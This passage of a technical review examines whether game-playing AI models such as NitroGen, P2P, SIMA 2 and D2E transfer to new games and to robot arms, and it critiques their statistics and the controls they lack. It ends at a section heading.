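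*Latent Bridge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robotics project that happens to share its name with Li and Shi's, predicts how the slow model's internal features change between calls, so that the fast part can continue with updated features. In simulated robot tasks, this method made 50–75% fewer calls to the slow model, kept 95–100% of the original performance, and ran episodes about 1.7 times as fast. Because the system calls the slow model only periodically, a robot may have to rely on a wrong prediction until the next call.

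### Committing to several actions at once

Robot policies that produce chunks of actions can compute the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one, but joining the two is difficult. Suppose the old chunk moves the arm over an obstacle and the new one, computed from a later image, moves it underneath. Either plan would work on its own, but switching between them halfway jerks the arm violently, and averaging them may send it into the obstacle.

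Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solved this with real-time chunking. Their method treats the new chunk like a damaged photograph, in which software fills in the missing part so that it fits the rest. Let $H$ be the number of actions in a chunk, $d$ the number that the robot carries out while the network computes, and $s$ the number between the start of one computation and the start of the next. The method gives action $i$ of the new chunk a weight

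$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

The policy builds a chunk by refining random numbers in several steps. At each step, real-time chunking pulls the draft towards the old chunk, with a strength that depends on $W_i$. With $H=16$, $d=4$ and $s=5$, the weight is 1 for the first four actions, because the robot will have carried out the old versions by the time the new chunk is ready. It then falls from 0.71 to 0.01 over the next seven. The last five actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the old chunk does not constrain them.

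This method needs no new training and works on real robots. Black and colleagues tested it on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a match, which the robot could do even with delays of more than 300 ms. The robot made the same movements 20% faster than one that stops to compute between chunks. They also built 12 fast-moving simulated tasks, because little moves on its own in the standard simulated tests and a policy can do well on them almost without using new observations.

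Smooth movement doesn't make the robot quick to react. If the mug changes direction just after a computation starts, the robot won't take this into account until the next computation has started and finished, which takes up to

$$(s+d)\,\Delta t,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time per action. In the example above, at 50 actions per second, that is 180 ms, and the mug travels 9 cm. The pull towards the old chunk may then delay the correction further, since it favours a plan that no longer fits the scene.

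Real-time chunking also takes extra computing time, which adds to the delay it is meant to hide. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) avoids this by training the policy to handle delays.

Game agents also commit to several actions in advance. In AutoPILOT, models send lists of key presses, which go out of date just as a robot's chunk of actions does. But key presses have no momentum, so the next list can begin with any key without causing a jerk. This is probably why robotics research deals with joining chunks smoothly, while work on game agents does not.

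### Transfer or a shared constraint

The game and robot versions look alike mainly because their designers faced the same constraint and drew on the same earlier work. Li and Shi based the design of their learned channel on LLaVA, which feeds images into a language model in much the same way. They compare their pair of models with voice assistants. They also cite robotics work, including SayCan (2022), in which a language model sets goals in words for a robot's existing skills, but they don't cite Helix or GR00T N1, both of which had already connected a slow network to a fast one through a learned channel.

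NVIDIA's researchers cite Kahneman's book as the inspiration for GR00T N1's two systems. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) had already applied the idea to robotics when it proposed training fast networks to imitate slow, deliberate planners. Lu and colleagues instead based GameSense on the observation that experienced players act on trained reflexes.

Black and colleagues compare real-time chunking with model predictive control, an older method from control engineering that plans over a moving window, computes while the machine runs and starts each new plan from the previous one. Lin and colleagues use a walking controller from the same family. Games played a small part in their project by helping to motivate it, though they were not the source of the technique. They cite the fighting-game and trading experiments of Kang and colleagues as evidence that delay matters.

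In *Beyond Single-Speed Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a single method for predicting both fast and slow changes. It did better than strong alternatives on Atari games, a driving simulator and simulated control tasks. This is evidence that one algorithm can suit all three kinds of problem, though none of the tests involved a physical machine.

Li and Shi came closest to testing transfer directly, by moving their method from Atari to a driving simulator. In the simulator, neither channel did better than the fast model alone, even on a route with junctions where the car had to choose the right turn. Their explanation is that the advice arrives late and describes a single past image, while most of driving is a tight loop of seeing and steering that the fast model already handles.

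*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful driving system. It predicts a path with about a quarter of the error of the path its large model produces directly, taking 32 ms per cycle. But this test compares predictions with recorded drives and doesn't let them steer the car. The comparison is also with the large model, so a fast model alone might do just as well.

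## Models trained on gameplay and tested in unfamiliar games

For a network trained on gameplay, playing a new game is a much easier test than controlling a robot arm. The input is still a screen image, the actions are still button presses, and the game software still handles grip and balance. If training on other games doesn't help the network in a new one, there is little reason to expect its weights to help a robot arm catch a mug.

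DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to use one network for many tasks. It used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a real robot arm, but it had trained on those tasks. Togelius has criticised it because its skills didn't transfer to many other virtual environments. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) groups Gato with the robot models RT-2 and OpenVLA because all three produce actions as tokens, much as a language model produces words.

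A test on "unseen" material may use new tasks in a familiar game or a game that is new to the model, and the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates the two. One agent in the survey trained on *Honkai: Star Rail* and then achieved milestone success rates of 80.0% and 83.6% in two side quests left out of its training, though the controls, menus and rules were already familiar. In a stricter test with browser games, a small model learned two or three games and then tried others. It succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts at the first task in each new game, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the alternatives.

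### Matching frames to key presses

Behaviour cloning turns gameplay into a prediction problem. The network receives a frame $o_t$ and gives every possible action a probability, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is what the player did. If the player jumped and the network gave jumping a probability of only 10%, the loss for that frame is large, and training raises the probability. Researchers therefore need to know which keys the player pressed.

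The most reliable way to get players' actions is to record them during play. For *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues had experienced players record more than 8,300 hours of 3D games at 20 frames per second, which gave about 600 million pairs of frames and actions. Software flagged suspicious recordings, such as those with one key held down more than 60% of the time, and people reviewed them.

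*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) gets players' actions from public videos that show a small picture of a gamepad in a corner, with the buttons the player is pressing lit up. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such video. Their software finds the gamepad by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joysticks. In a test against recorded inputs, the network read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. The joystick readings were less exact, with an $R^2$ of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

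Before training the policy, the researchers covered the gamepad shown in the videos so that the policy couldn't read the button presses off the screen. They also removed stretches in which the player was idle more than half the time, because a model trained on the full data was idle too often. This left 40,000 hours of gameplay from more than 1,000 games. The labels still contain errors, and the overlay software shows each press slightly late. This delay matters most for the quick reactions that a robot might learn from games.

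Most gameplay video does not show the player's inputs, but an inverse dynamics model, such as the one Choi and colleagues built for D2E, can estimate them. This is easier than playing the game because the model also receives the frames after the action. For example, if the view swings left, the player probably moved the mouse left. *Pixels to Play* (2025) describes an earlier Minecraft model that learned mostly from online video labelled this way.

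More video with estimated labels doesn't necessarily produce a better player. Yue and colleagues labelled about ten times as much public video as they had recorded, pretrained a 600-million-parameter model on that video, then fine-tuned it on their own recordings. The model predicted people's key presses better than one trained on the recordings alone, but human judges didn't significantly prefer the way it played. Yue and colleagues suspect it had picked up odd movements from unrelated games.

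Training data can also come from a program instead of a human player. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent build 41 small Roblox games and write a scripted player for each. The scripted player reads exact positions from the game engine but acts through the keyboard and mouse, and only its successful attempts become training data. In Minecraft, Liu and colleagues compared 8.7 hours of scripted play with the same amount of human play. On tasks left out of training, the model trained on scripted play had a success rate 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points higher. An hour of clean, purposeful play can evidently be more useful for training than an hour of ordinary play, at least for tasks that someone can write a program to solve.

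### NitroGen and the 52% figure

Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on their 40,000 hours of gameplay, using an architecture adapted from NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1. They removed the parts that take in language and the robot's own state. The remaining network receives a single frame and produces a chunk of 16 gamepad actions. Because the design moved from robots to games, NitroGen isn't evidence that game-trained weights help robots.

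The test of transfer in NitroGen is well designed. For each of two games, the researchers pretrained the model on everything except that game, fine-tuned it on recordings of the game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computing. Across different amounts of recordings, pretraining improved task completion by an average of 10% in a roguelike viewed from above at an angle and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game.

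The often-quoted 52% improvement is the best result from this test. It applies to combat in the role-playing game after NitroGen was fine-tuned on 30 hours of that game, so the game was no longer "unseen" when the model was tested. Navigation improved by 25% and game-specific tasks by 5%.

Magne and colleagues' text gives all these gains in relative terms, without the underlying success rates. A relative gain of 52% could be a rise from 10% to about 15%, which would leave the model nearly useless by itself, or from 50% to 76%. The comparison shows that the pretrained weights helped, but not how well the resulting model played.

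Magne and colleagues also trained NitroGen on the full dataset and tested it, without fine-tuning, on 30 tasks in ten games. It did about as well in levels that the game generates anew each time as in fixed levels that it might have memorised. This suggests that it can handle new levels, which is a more limited ability than handling new games.

### An open model that plays in real time

The games NitroGen plays freeze while it computes, but Yue and colleagues wanted a model that could make 20 decisions per second on a consumer graphics card. Their model, Pixels2Play or P2P, uses the last 200 frames, or ten seconds of play, each 192 by 192 pixels. For each frame, the main network runs once and passes its result to a much smaller network, which outputs the action in eight parts: four for keys, two for mouse movement and two for mouse buttons. This is about five times as fast as having the main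 network output every part.

The researchers trained models of four sizes and tested them in two simple games they had made, a hovercraft race and a shooter. The table gives the average of 16 runs. Speeds were measured on an Nvidia RTX 5090 while a second graphics card rendered the game. The shooter score is hits made minus hits taken.

| Parameters | Frames per second | Time per lap (s) | Shooter score |
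|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 80 | 41.1 | 25.3 |
| 300 million | 64 | 41.7 | 25.1 |
| 600 million | 62 | 38.1 | 26.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 40 | 36.8 | 26.6 |

Even the largest model runs at twice the required speed. It also performed best on average, although the differences between models are small compared with the variation between runs. The smallest model's lap times had a standard deviation of 8.8 seconds.

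Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, measured the speed of both released models on a cheaper card, the RTX 5080. The smallest P2P model took 40 ms per decision, still within its 50 ms limit. NitroGen took 51 ms to produce 18 actions, which cover 300 ms of play. It therefore acts on a new image only about three times per second, and the mug sliding across the table would move 15 centimetres between those images.

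P2P's test games, including *DOOM* and *Quake*, are all in its training data. The results therefore show that a general game-playing policy can be fast, but not that it can play games it wasn't trained on.

### Causal confusion

A policy that copies people can learn the wrong reason for what they do. If a car's brake light is visible in the recordings, it is on in most frames where the driver is braking, so the policy may learn to brake because the light is on. Such a policy predicts the recordings well but fails to stop for an obstacle when it drives, because the light comes on only after someone brakes. Relying on a cue that accompanies an action instead of on the action's cause is called causal confusion.

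In games, the misleading cue is often the previous action. A player who is holding the forward key will usually still be holding it 50 ms later, so a model that repeats the last action can predict recorded play well but still be bad at avoiding walls. The problem gets worse as decisions become more frequent, so it also matters for fast robot control. Yue and colleagues still give P2P its past actions because this makes the model hold keys down for realistic lengths of time.

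They first studied the problem in a toy task, where the inputs show whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on, along with some random noise. Their measure is

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light, no obstacle}).$$

A high value means the network brakes for obstacles and ignores the light. Deeper networks learned this faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule would solve the task.

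Real games have no such clean list of causes. For P2P, Yue and colleagues take a recorded sequence of frames $o$ and actions $a$ and replace each frame, with a probability of one half, with a frame from a different scene in the same game. They leave the actions unchanged and measure how much the model's prediction changes:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(o, a) \,\|\, \pi(\tilde{o}, a)\big),$$

where $\tilde{o}$ is the altered sequence. If the prediction barely changes, the model was mostly copying its earlier actions. The score rose with the size of the model and the amount of data, except with very little data.

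This is useful evidence that scale reduces one kind of causal confusion, but the score only measures whether the model uses the picture, not whether it uses the right part of it. A model that brakes whenever a brake light is visible would score well. The frames also come from familiar games. If every enemy in the training games is red, a policy that shoots at red things will perform well on those games but fail in a game with blue enemies.

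Liu and colleagues' games partly address this problem. Many tasks come in pairs that share a scene but have different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. A policy that always shoots at red targets will fail the blue task.

### New games without practice

Liu and colleagues also tested several models in five games from *OmniGameArena*, built specially in Unreal Engine 5. The models had no practice in these games, and the games paused while the models computed. Scores are normalised, and higher is better. Script2Play is Liu and colleagues' own model.

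| Model | Gameplay used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| P2P | more than 8,300 hours, human | 0.037 |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, human | 0.064 |
| GameScaling-9B | 1,600 hours, human | 0.361 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | not listed | 0.473 |
| Script2Play | 150 hours, scripted | 0.640 |

P2P and NitroGen could do almost nothing. Liu and colleagues give scores for random actions in three of the five games. Across those three, random actions average 0.032, P2P 0.029, and NitroGen 0.060.

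The comparison puts NitroGen and P2P at a disadvantage because the tasks come with written instructions, which NitroGen can't process and P2P can follow only if they are simple and familiar. Script2Play started as a vision-language model that could already read instructions and recognise objects. Liu and colleagues also chose which skills to teach it partly by looking at the tasks in public benchmarks. The table therefore can't show that scripted play is better than human play in general, but it does show that tens of thousands of hours of gameplay aren't enough by themselves. Gemini, a general-purpose model, did better than every model trained on human play, although it might not have done so without the pauses.

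Malyshau tested P2P and NitroGen on the first level of *Quake*, again with pauses. Neither finished it in five attempts. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, and NitroGen had to play through an improvised gamepad-to-keyboard conversion that had no jump button. *Quake* is in P2P's training data, so unfamiliarity can't explain that model's failure. Malyshau's own small model, trained only on the *Quake* recordings from the P2P dataset, consistently got further but also failed to finish the level in 40 attempts.

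### SIMA 2 in *ASKA* and Minecraft

The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 on seven commercial games and three research environments, then tested it in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. In both games, which were new to it, SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by over 10%. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 managed only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 managed 26. Each kind had 15 different starting set-ups, so this count doesn't show how reliably SIMA 2 succeeded.

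For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played *ASKA* or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they completed about 32% of a sample of tasks in *ASKA* and 19% in Minecraft. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human newcomer, but cautions against relying too heavily on the comparison. When people failed, it was mostly because they ran out of time, whereas the agent explored badly. People also learned the game within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as newcomers.

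Neither game was entirely new to SIMA 2. *ASKA* shares gathering, crafting and combat with *Valheim*, a Viking survival game in the training set. *Minecraft* was not in the agent's gameplay training, but there is a lot of material about it online, and Google's Gemini, the model SIMA 2 is built on, has knowledge of its objects and terms. That knowledge isn't enough to play, since two Gemini models without gameplay training completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in SIMA 2's *training* environments. SIMA 1, which had gameplay training but not Gemini, did badly in new games. Combining Gemini with gameplay training probably explains most of SIMA 2's improvement, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

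SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human recordings. One Gemini model suggests tasks, another scores videos of the attempts, and the agent trains on the results. On a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks, it first passed fewer than a quarter and eventually passed them all. The Gemini model that supplied the training scores also graded these results, which makes them weaker evidence of improvement. Better evidence comes from a separate trial in which people gave the agent instructions. It got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

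*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance and Peking University, describes a model that, like SIMA 2, uses the same keyboard and mouse as a person. The model was trained on more than 500 billion tokens of gameplay and other data, and the paper reports nearly human-level results in unfamiliar web games. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on four maps of ViZDoom, the research version of *Doom*, the model earned an average reward of 14.5 without having trained there. GPT-5, a general model, earned 11.3, so the gameplay training gave only a moderate advantage.

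*Lumine* (2025) focuses on one large game, *Genshin Impact*. Its model learned to interact with objects first, then basic combat and menus, and finally the game's special mechanisms and navigation. This order fits NitroGen's results, in which combat transferred well and skills specific to one game hardly transferred. For Script2Play, Liu and colleagues adapted Lumine's way of writing mouse movements and key presses as text.

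### Changing the controls, the camera or the goal

A shared set of controls lets a network run in a new game, but the buttons may do different things there. NitroGen always outputs the same 16 buttons and two joysticks, yet the button for "jump" in one game may be the button for "attack" in another. It can still choose the right button if the new game follows the conventions of its genre. SIMA 2 can also use the labels on the screen. Mouse sensitivity also varies, so the same movement turns the view further in some games than in others. Yue and colleagues set the sensitivity by hand for each game and warn that a high setting makes small corrections difficult.

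Yue and colleagues found that P2P played worse partly because their training software and game-playing software shrank the frames with different functions, even though the results looked identical to people. Varying the colours, blur and angle of the training images helped.

Models can handle larger visual changes if their training games are varied enough. Script2Play learned in Roblox and Minecraft, with many themes, characters and camera angles, and still worked in Unreal Engine games. A version that Liu and colleagues trained on Minecraft alone scored 0.028 in the Unreal Engine games, although it also had less data and started from a different model. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Player-1* that transfer between games increased with the variety of the synthetic training games.

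Models have more difficulty when the player's task changes. Liu and colleagues trained versions of their model on different combinations of Roblox games and tested each version in three of the Unreal Engine games. *Monster Shoot* requires aiming, *Obstacle Run3D* requires running and jumping, and *Last Stand* requires dodging.

| Training games | *Monster Shoot* | *Obstacle Run3D* | *Last Stand* |
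|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Running and jumping | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 |
| Running, jumping and dodging | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.427 |
| None (random actions) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

A skill carried over to a different game engine when the model had practised it, and almost never otherwise. Versions without combat training scored nothing in *Monster Shoot*, even though they had all learned to move around in a 3D world with the same controls.

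Unstated goals cause similar trouble. On two of the ViZDoom maps, the instruction is to kill enemies, but a player also has to find ammunition and health supplies. Script2Play acts on a single frame, so it has no memory of where it has already searched. On one of these maps it scored 4.1, compared with 22.9 on a map where it only had to defend a line.

Training on poorly matched games can lower a model's score in an unfamiliar one. Adding running and jumping games to the dodging games in the training data lowered the *Last Stand* score from 0.744 to 0.427, because the model kept moving forward and fell off sooner. Adding combat games reduced the share of dodging data just as much but didn't lower the score, so the smaller share doesn't explain the drop.

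## Gameplay pretraining tested on robot tasks

In the last of the game experiments, adding running and jumping games to a model's training made it worse at a dodging game. Controlling a robot arm differs from playing any game far more than two games differ from each other, so pretraining on gameplay could easily fail to help a robot's network, or even harm it. Choi and colleagues tested this in D2E ("desktop to embodied AI"), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They pretrained a network on gameplay, fine-tuned it on robot data, and compared it with the same network fine-tuned on the same robot data without the gameplay pretraining.

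### From key presses to a robot policy

D2E's recorder captures the screen at 60 frames per second, along with every key press and mouse movement, and timestamps them all. Software then turns the recording into a sequence of events written as tokens. The event for releasing the spacebar, for example, consists of an opening marker, the word "keyboard", three digits for the time in steps of 10 ms, the key, the word "release" and a closing marker.

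Many earlier inverse dynamics models divide time into ticks of, say, 50 ms and make a prediction for every tick. If a player holds the forward key for five seconds and does nothing else, such a model makes 100 predictions. D2E's model predicts only two events, a press and a release, which leaves more of its limited input for frames in which something happens.

The inverse dynamics model starts as InternVL3-1B, a vision-language model with about one billion parameters. It learns to infer each action from the frames around it by reducing

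$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log P_\theta\left(a_t \mid o_{1:t+\tau},\, a_{1:t-1}\right)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the player's action, $a_{1:t-1}$ are the earlier actions, and $o_{1:t+\tau}$ are all the frames up to a time $\tau$ after the action. The later frames matter because a key press takes a moment to show on the screen. Without them, the model got 38.6% of keyboard events right on average across six games. That rose to 49.2% with 50 ms of later frames and 73.0% with 100 ms. Looking further ahead helped little, so Choi and colleagues chose 100 ms.

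The model labeled 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay. The researchers searched for each game's name plus "no commentary", to avoid videos with talking or editing, and cut out the introductions and endings. All of the footage comes from the 20 games the model was trained on, which helps because it is less accurate in new games. In *Battlefield 6*, which was not in its training data, it got 48% of keyboard events right, compared with 62% for a model trained on that game.

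The labels may be worse than these percentages suggest. Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, rescored the public version of the labelling model on six games. They divided time into 50 ms slots and required the predicted key events in each slot to match the real ones exactly. Keyboard accuracy was 16% when they counted only slots with a real or predicted event, and 70% when they also counted empty slots as correct. D2E's 73.0% is close to the higher figure, although its written definition excludes empty slots. Shan and colleagues don't claim to know which method produced the published number. The 16% is also harsh, because a key press predicted one slot late counts as two errors.

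Choi and colleagues then pretrained two versions of InternVL3-1B to predict actions. They trained one with three passes over the 259 hours of recorded human play, and the other with one pass over the pseudo-labelled videos followed by the same three passes.

A robot arm can't use key presses, so the network's outputs change for fine-tuning. In the main arm test, the network receives images from two cameras, the arm's current position and a written instruction, and a new output layer produces eight arm movements at a time. The rest of the network, which turns pictures and words into internal features, carries over from the games. The baseline is InternVL3-1B with the same output layer and robot training, but no gameplay training.

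### Three simulated tests

In LIBERO, the main test, a simulated robot arm moves household objects. Its four standard suites each contain ten tasks. Spatial varies the layout of the scene, Object varies the things to pick up, and Goal varies what the arm must do with them. Long has tasks with several steps, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Choi and colleagues ran 500 attempts per suite.

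Meta-World is another set of simulated arm tasks, sorted by difficulty. CANVAS tests navigation in simulated places such as an office and an orchard, with either precise or misleading instructions. The table gives success rates in per cent, including those from the one test on a real arm.

| Test | No gameplay | Human play | Human play and pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 94.4 | 95.8 | 89.6 |
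| LIBERO Object | 97.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| LIBERO Goal | 93.6 | 98.6 | 93.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| **LIBERO average** | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| **Meta-World average** | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| **CANVAS total** | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| **Real arm** | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Pretraining on human gameplay raised the LIBERO average by 11.8 points, and more than four fifths of that gain came from the Long suite. The average on the other three suites rose only from 95.0% to 97.6%, but it was already close to the maximum.

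The gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline's 54.2% on Long, which is far below its other scores. The training curves suggest that the baseline may not have finished learning the longer tasks. It made little progress for about the first 1,000 of its 15,005 fine-tuning steps, while the network pretrained on games improved from the start. Fine-tuning both networks for longer would show whether gameplay pretraining improves a robot policy's final performance or only helps it reach the same level sooner. Either would be useful, but faster learning matters less to someone who can train for longer.

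Choi and colleagues also stress that their network matches or beats models up to seven times its size, such as OpenVLA, which scores 76.5%. Gameplay pretraining explains only part of that result, because their baseline already scores 84.8% without it, and OpenVLA reaches 97.1% with the newer fine-tuning recipe they used for their own network.

The Meta-World gain comes mostly from the averaging method. The benchmark's 50 tasks are usually divided into 28 easy, 11 medium, 6 hard and 5 very hard ones, and the published percentages fit this division with ten attempts per task. The reported average gives each difficulty level the same weight, so the five hardest tasks count as much as the 28 easiest. Pretraining on human play raised successes on the five hardest tasks from 4 to 10 out of 50, but lowered them on the easy tasks from 155 to 150 out of 280. If every task counts equally, the score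 rises from 35.2% to 37.0%, a difference of nine successes in 500 attempts, which could easily be chance.

Pretraining on human play alone made no difference on CANVAS. The percentages correspond to 113 successes in 150 runs both with and without it. The version with pseudo-labels succeeded 125 times, and ten of the twelve extra successes came from two settings with misleading instructions, the orchard and a pavement. The 95% confidence interval for this eight-point gain runs from about −1 to +17 points, so it is also compatible with no effect.

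Choi and colleagues suggest that pseudo-labels hurt the arm's performance because handling objects needs precise supervision, whereas navigation depends more on planning. This is plausible, given how many of the labels seem to be wrong or mistimed. But the navigation gain is too uncertain to need an explanation yet. The evidence for the loss on LIBERO is stronger. On the three suites with shorter tasks, the network with pseudo-labels averaged 93.9%, slightly below the network trained without gameplay.

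### Thirty attempts on a real arm

In the physical test, an SO101 robot arm had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. Choi and colleagues recorded 208 demonstrations and placed the cube at five different positions in front of a green screen. The baseline succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts (70%), and the two networks pretrained on games each succeeded in 24 (80%), so the evidence that weights from this gameplay help a physical robot is a difference of three successes in 30 attempts.

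The standard 95% confidence interval for the difference between two success rates is

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n} + \frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p_1 = 0.8$, $\hat p_0 = 0.7$ and $n = 30$, this gives 10 ± 22 percentage points, or roughly −12 to +32. The result is compatible with gameplay pretraining making the arm somewhat worse, making no difference or making it much better. It is evidence against a large harm, but it doesn't justify the conclusion in D2E that the pretraining "transfers effectively to real-world hardware". Pooling the two pretrained networks, with 48 successes in 60 attempts, narrows the interval only to about −9 to +29.

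The number of attempts is also uncertain. An appendix to D2E describes the 30 attempts as two per cube position, but with five positions that would make only ten. Success rates of 70% and 80% are possible with either number. With ten attempts per network, the interval for the difference would run from about −28 to +48 percentage points.

An experiment needs about 290 attempts per network to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise in success rate from 70% to 80%. If each attempt took a minute, including putting the cube back, testing two networks would take about ten hours. This would be tedious but feasible, and far more informative than another simulated benchmark.

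The task also doesn't test quick reactions, which seem to be what games are most likely to teach. The cube lies still until the arm reaches it, so reacting faster doesn't help. Black and colleagues pointed out that the same is true of most standard simulated tasks. Having the arm catch the sliding mug would better test whether pretraining on *Apex Legends* gameplay helps.

### Gameplay added to a robot model

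InternVL3-1B had no robot training before fine-tuning, so D2E tests only whether gameplay helps a model that starts without any. Most people building a robot today would start from a model that already has robot training and would want to know whether gameplay improves it further. Shan and colleagues tested this with InternVLA-A1.5, a model built for robot control.

The training data was 223 hours of human play from D2E, from the same 20 games, with no pseudo-labels. The network receives up to one second of past frames and key presses and learns to predict the player's actions over the next second. It also learns to produce features that help a separate video model with fixed weights predict the next second of video.

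For this second task, Shan and colleagues blocked the part of the network that predicts the picture from using the actions given as input during training. While the network learns to predict a sequence of actions, it receives the correct earlier ones, as language models do in training. If the part that predicts the picture could use them, it would learn to rely on future key presses, which it would never have when controlling a robot.

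The researchers fine-tuned the gameplay-trained network and the original model separately on each LIBERO suite. Each resulting policy made 500 attempts.

| Suite | Without gameplay (%) | With gameplay (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.4 | 92.6 | +9.2 |
| Object | 92.0 | 98.8 | +6.8 |
| Goal | 88.4 | 88.6 | +0.2 |
| Long | 79.8 | 82.2 | +2.4 |
| **All** | 85.90 | 90.55 | +4.65 |

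LIBERO scores also rose after gameplay pretraining in this second experiment, but the gains were in different suites. D2E's gain was almost entirely in Long, whereas here Spatial and Object account for 80 of the 93 extra successes and Long for 12. Choi and colleagues expect transfer partly because play consists of long sequences directed at a goal. That predicts the pattern in D2E but fits the second experiment badly. A simpler explanation is that gameplay helped most where each baseline had room to improve, though this doesn't fit perfectly either, because Long was the weakest suite for both baselines.

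With gameplay pretraining, the network did better on 24 of the 40 tasks, worse on 10 and the same on 6. It put two mugs on two plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14. It put a tin of soup and a tin of tomato sauce in a basket in only 24 of 50, down from 42. But on a very similar task, with soup and cream cheese, its successes rose from 35 to 47. No obvious feature of *Stardew Valley* or *Counter-Strike 2* explains why gameplay would help with one basket task and hurt the other.

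These differences are too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts. They could come from the gameplay or from the differences that arise whenever a network is retrained. Shan and colleagues trained each policy only once, so they can't separate the two. The overall gain of 4.65 points has an interval of about 2.7 to 6.6 points, which accounts for chance in the attempts but not in training. The experiment has only four pairs of training runs, one per suite. All four favoured gameplay, one of them by a single success. If gameplay had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, all four would favour it one time in 16.

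*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) gives some idea of how much scores vary by chance between training runs. It describes three kinds of policy, each trained three times from different random starting points, whose scores on individual LIBERO suites had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Compared with that variation, most of the gains after gameplay are far too large to be chance. But those policies averaged over 95%, and the scores of a network that still fails about half of its tasks, like the D2E baseline on Long, may vary much more.

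### The missing control

Neither experiment shows that the games themselves caused the gain, because the networks with gameplay also had more training. In the experiment by Shan and colleagues, the gameplay stage used about 1.6 million training samples, two and a half times as many as the robot stage for each suite. The comparison network got no other training in place of those samples. Shan and colleagues say that their result can't separate the effect of the games from that of the additional training. D2E has the same problem, because its baseline also went straight to the robot data.

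Extra training could help for reasons that have little to do with games. A network that has only produced text might benefit from any practice at producing actions, and one that has mostly processed single photographs might benefit from any video. Longer training on any data might also help the network learn faster afterward.

The shuffled control described earlier, which keeps the videos but pairs them with the wrong key presses, would separate some of these. Let $S$ be the success rate on the robot after each kind of pretraining. Then

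$$S_{\text{game}} - S_{\text{none}} = \left(S_{\text{game}} - S_{\text{shuffled}}\right) + \left(S_{\text{shuffled}} - S_{\text{none}}\right).$$

The difference $S_{\text{game}} - S_{\text{shuffled}}$ measures the value of having actions that match the pictures, which is the reason for using gameplay instead of ordinary video. The difference $S_{\text{shuffled}} - S_{\text{none}}$ measures the effect of everything else, such as exposure to video, practice with the format and additional training. It could be negative, because a network trained on shuffled actions learns to ignore the picture. The low shuffled score would then exaggerate the value of real gameplay, so the comparison needs a second control.

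That control would use an equal amount of training on material that isn't a game. D2E's recorder also works for browsing the web or using office software, so researchers could record 259 hours of that and train on it in the same way. If those recordings helped a robot arm as much as *Minecraft* did, that would be evidence against the theory that games teach something special about seeing and acting. Shan and colleagues could use ordinary video of people in kitchens for the part of the training that predicts future frames, since that part doesn't need key presses. Another useful test would give the baseline the same amount of additional training on robot data, which is the alternative a robotics team would consider.

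These controls would be cheap. Training the D2E labelling model for five passes over the 259 hours cost about $800, so three passes with shuffled key presses should cost roughly $500, plus the robot fine-tuning. Repeating each version with several random starting points would multiply the cost, but the total would still be small by the standards of robotics.

One result in D2E is evidence against the idea that any extra training helps. The version with pseudo-labels trained for longer than the version with only human play, but scored 4.4 points lower on LIBERO. Unless that difference was luck, what the network trains on evidently matters. But this comparison can't show that clean gameplay is better than clean recordings of something else.

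### How well LIBERO predicts real robots

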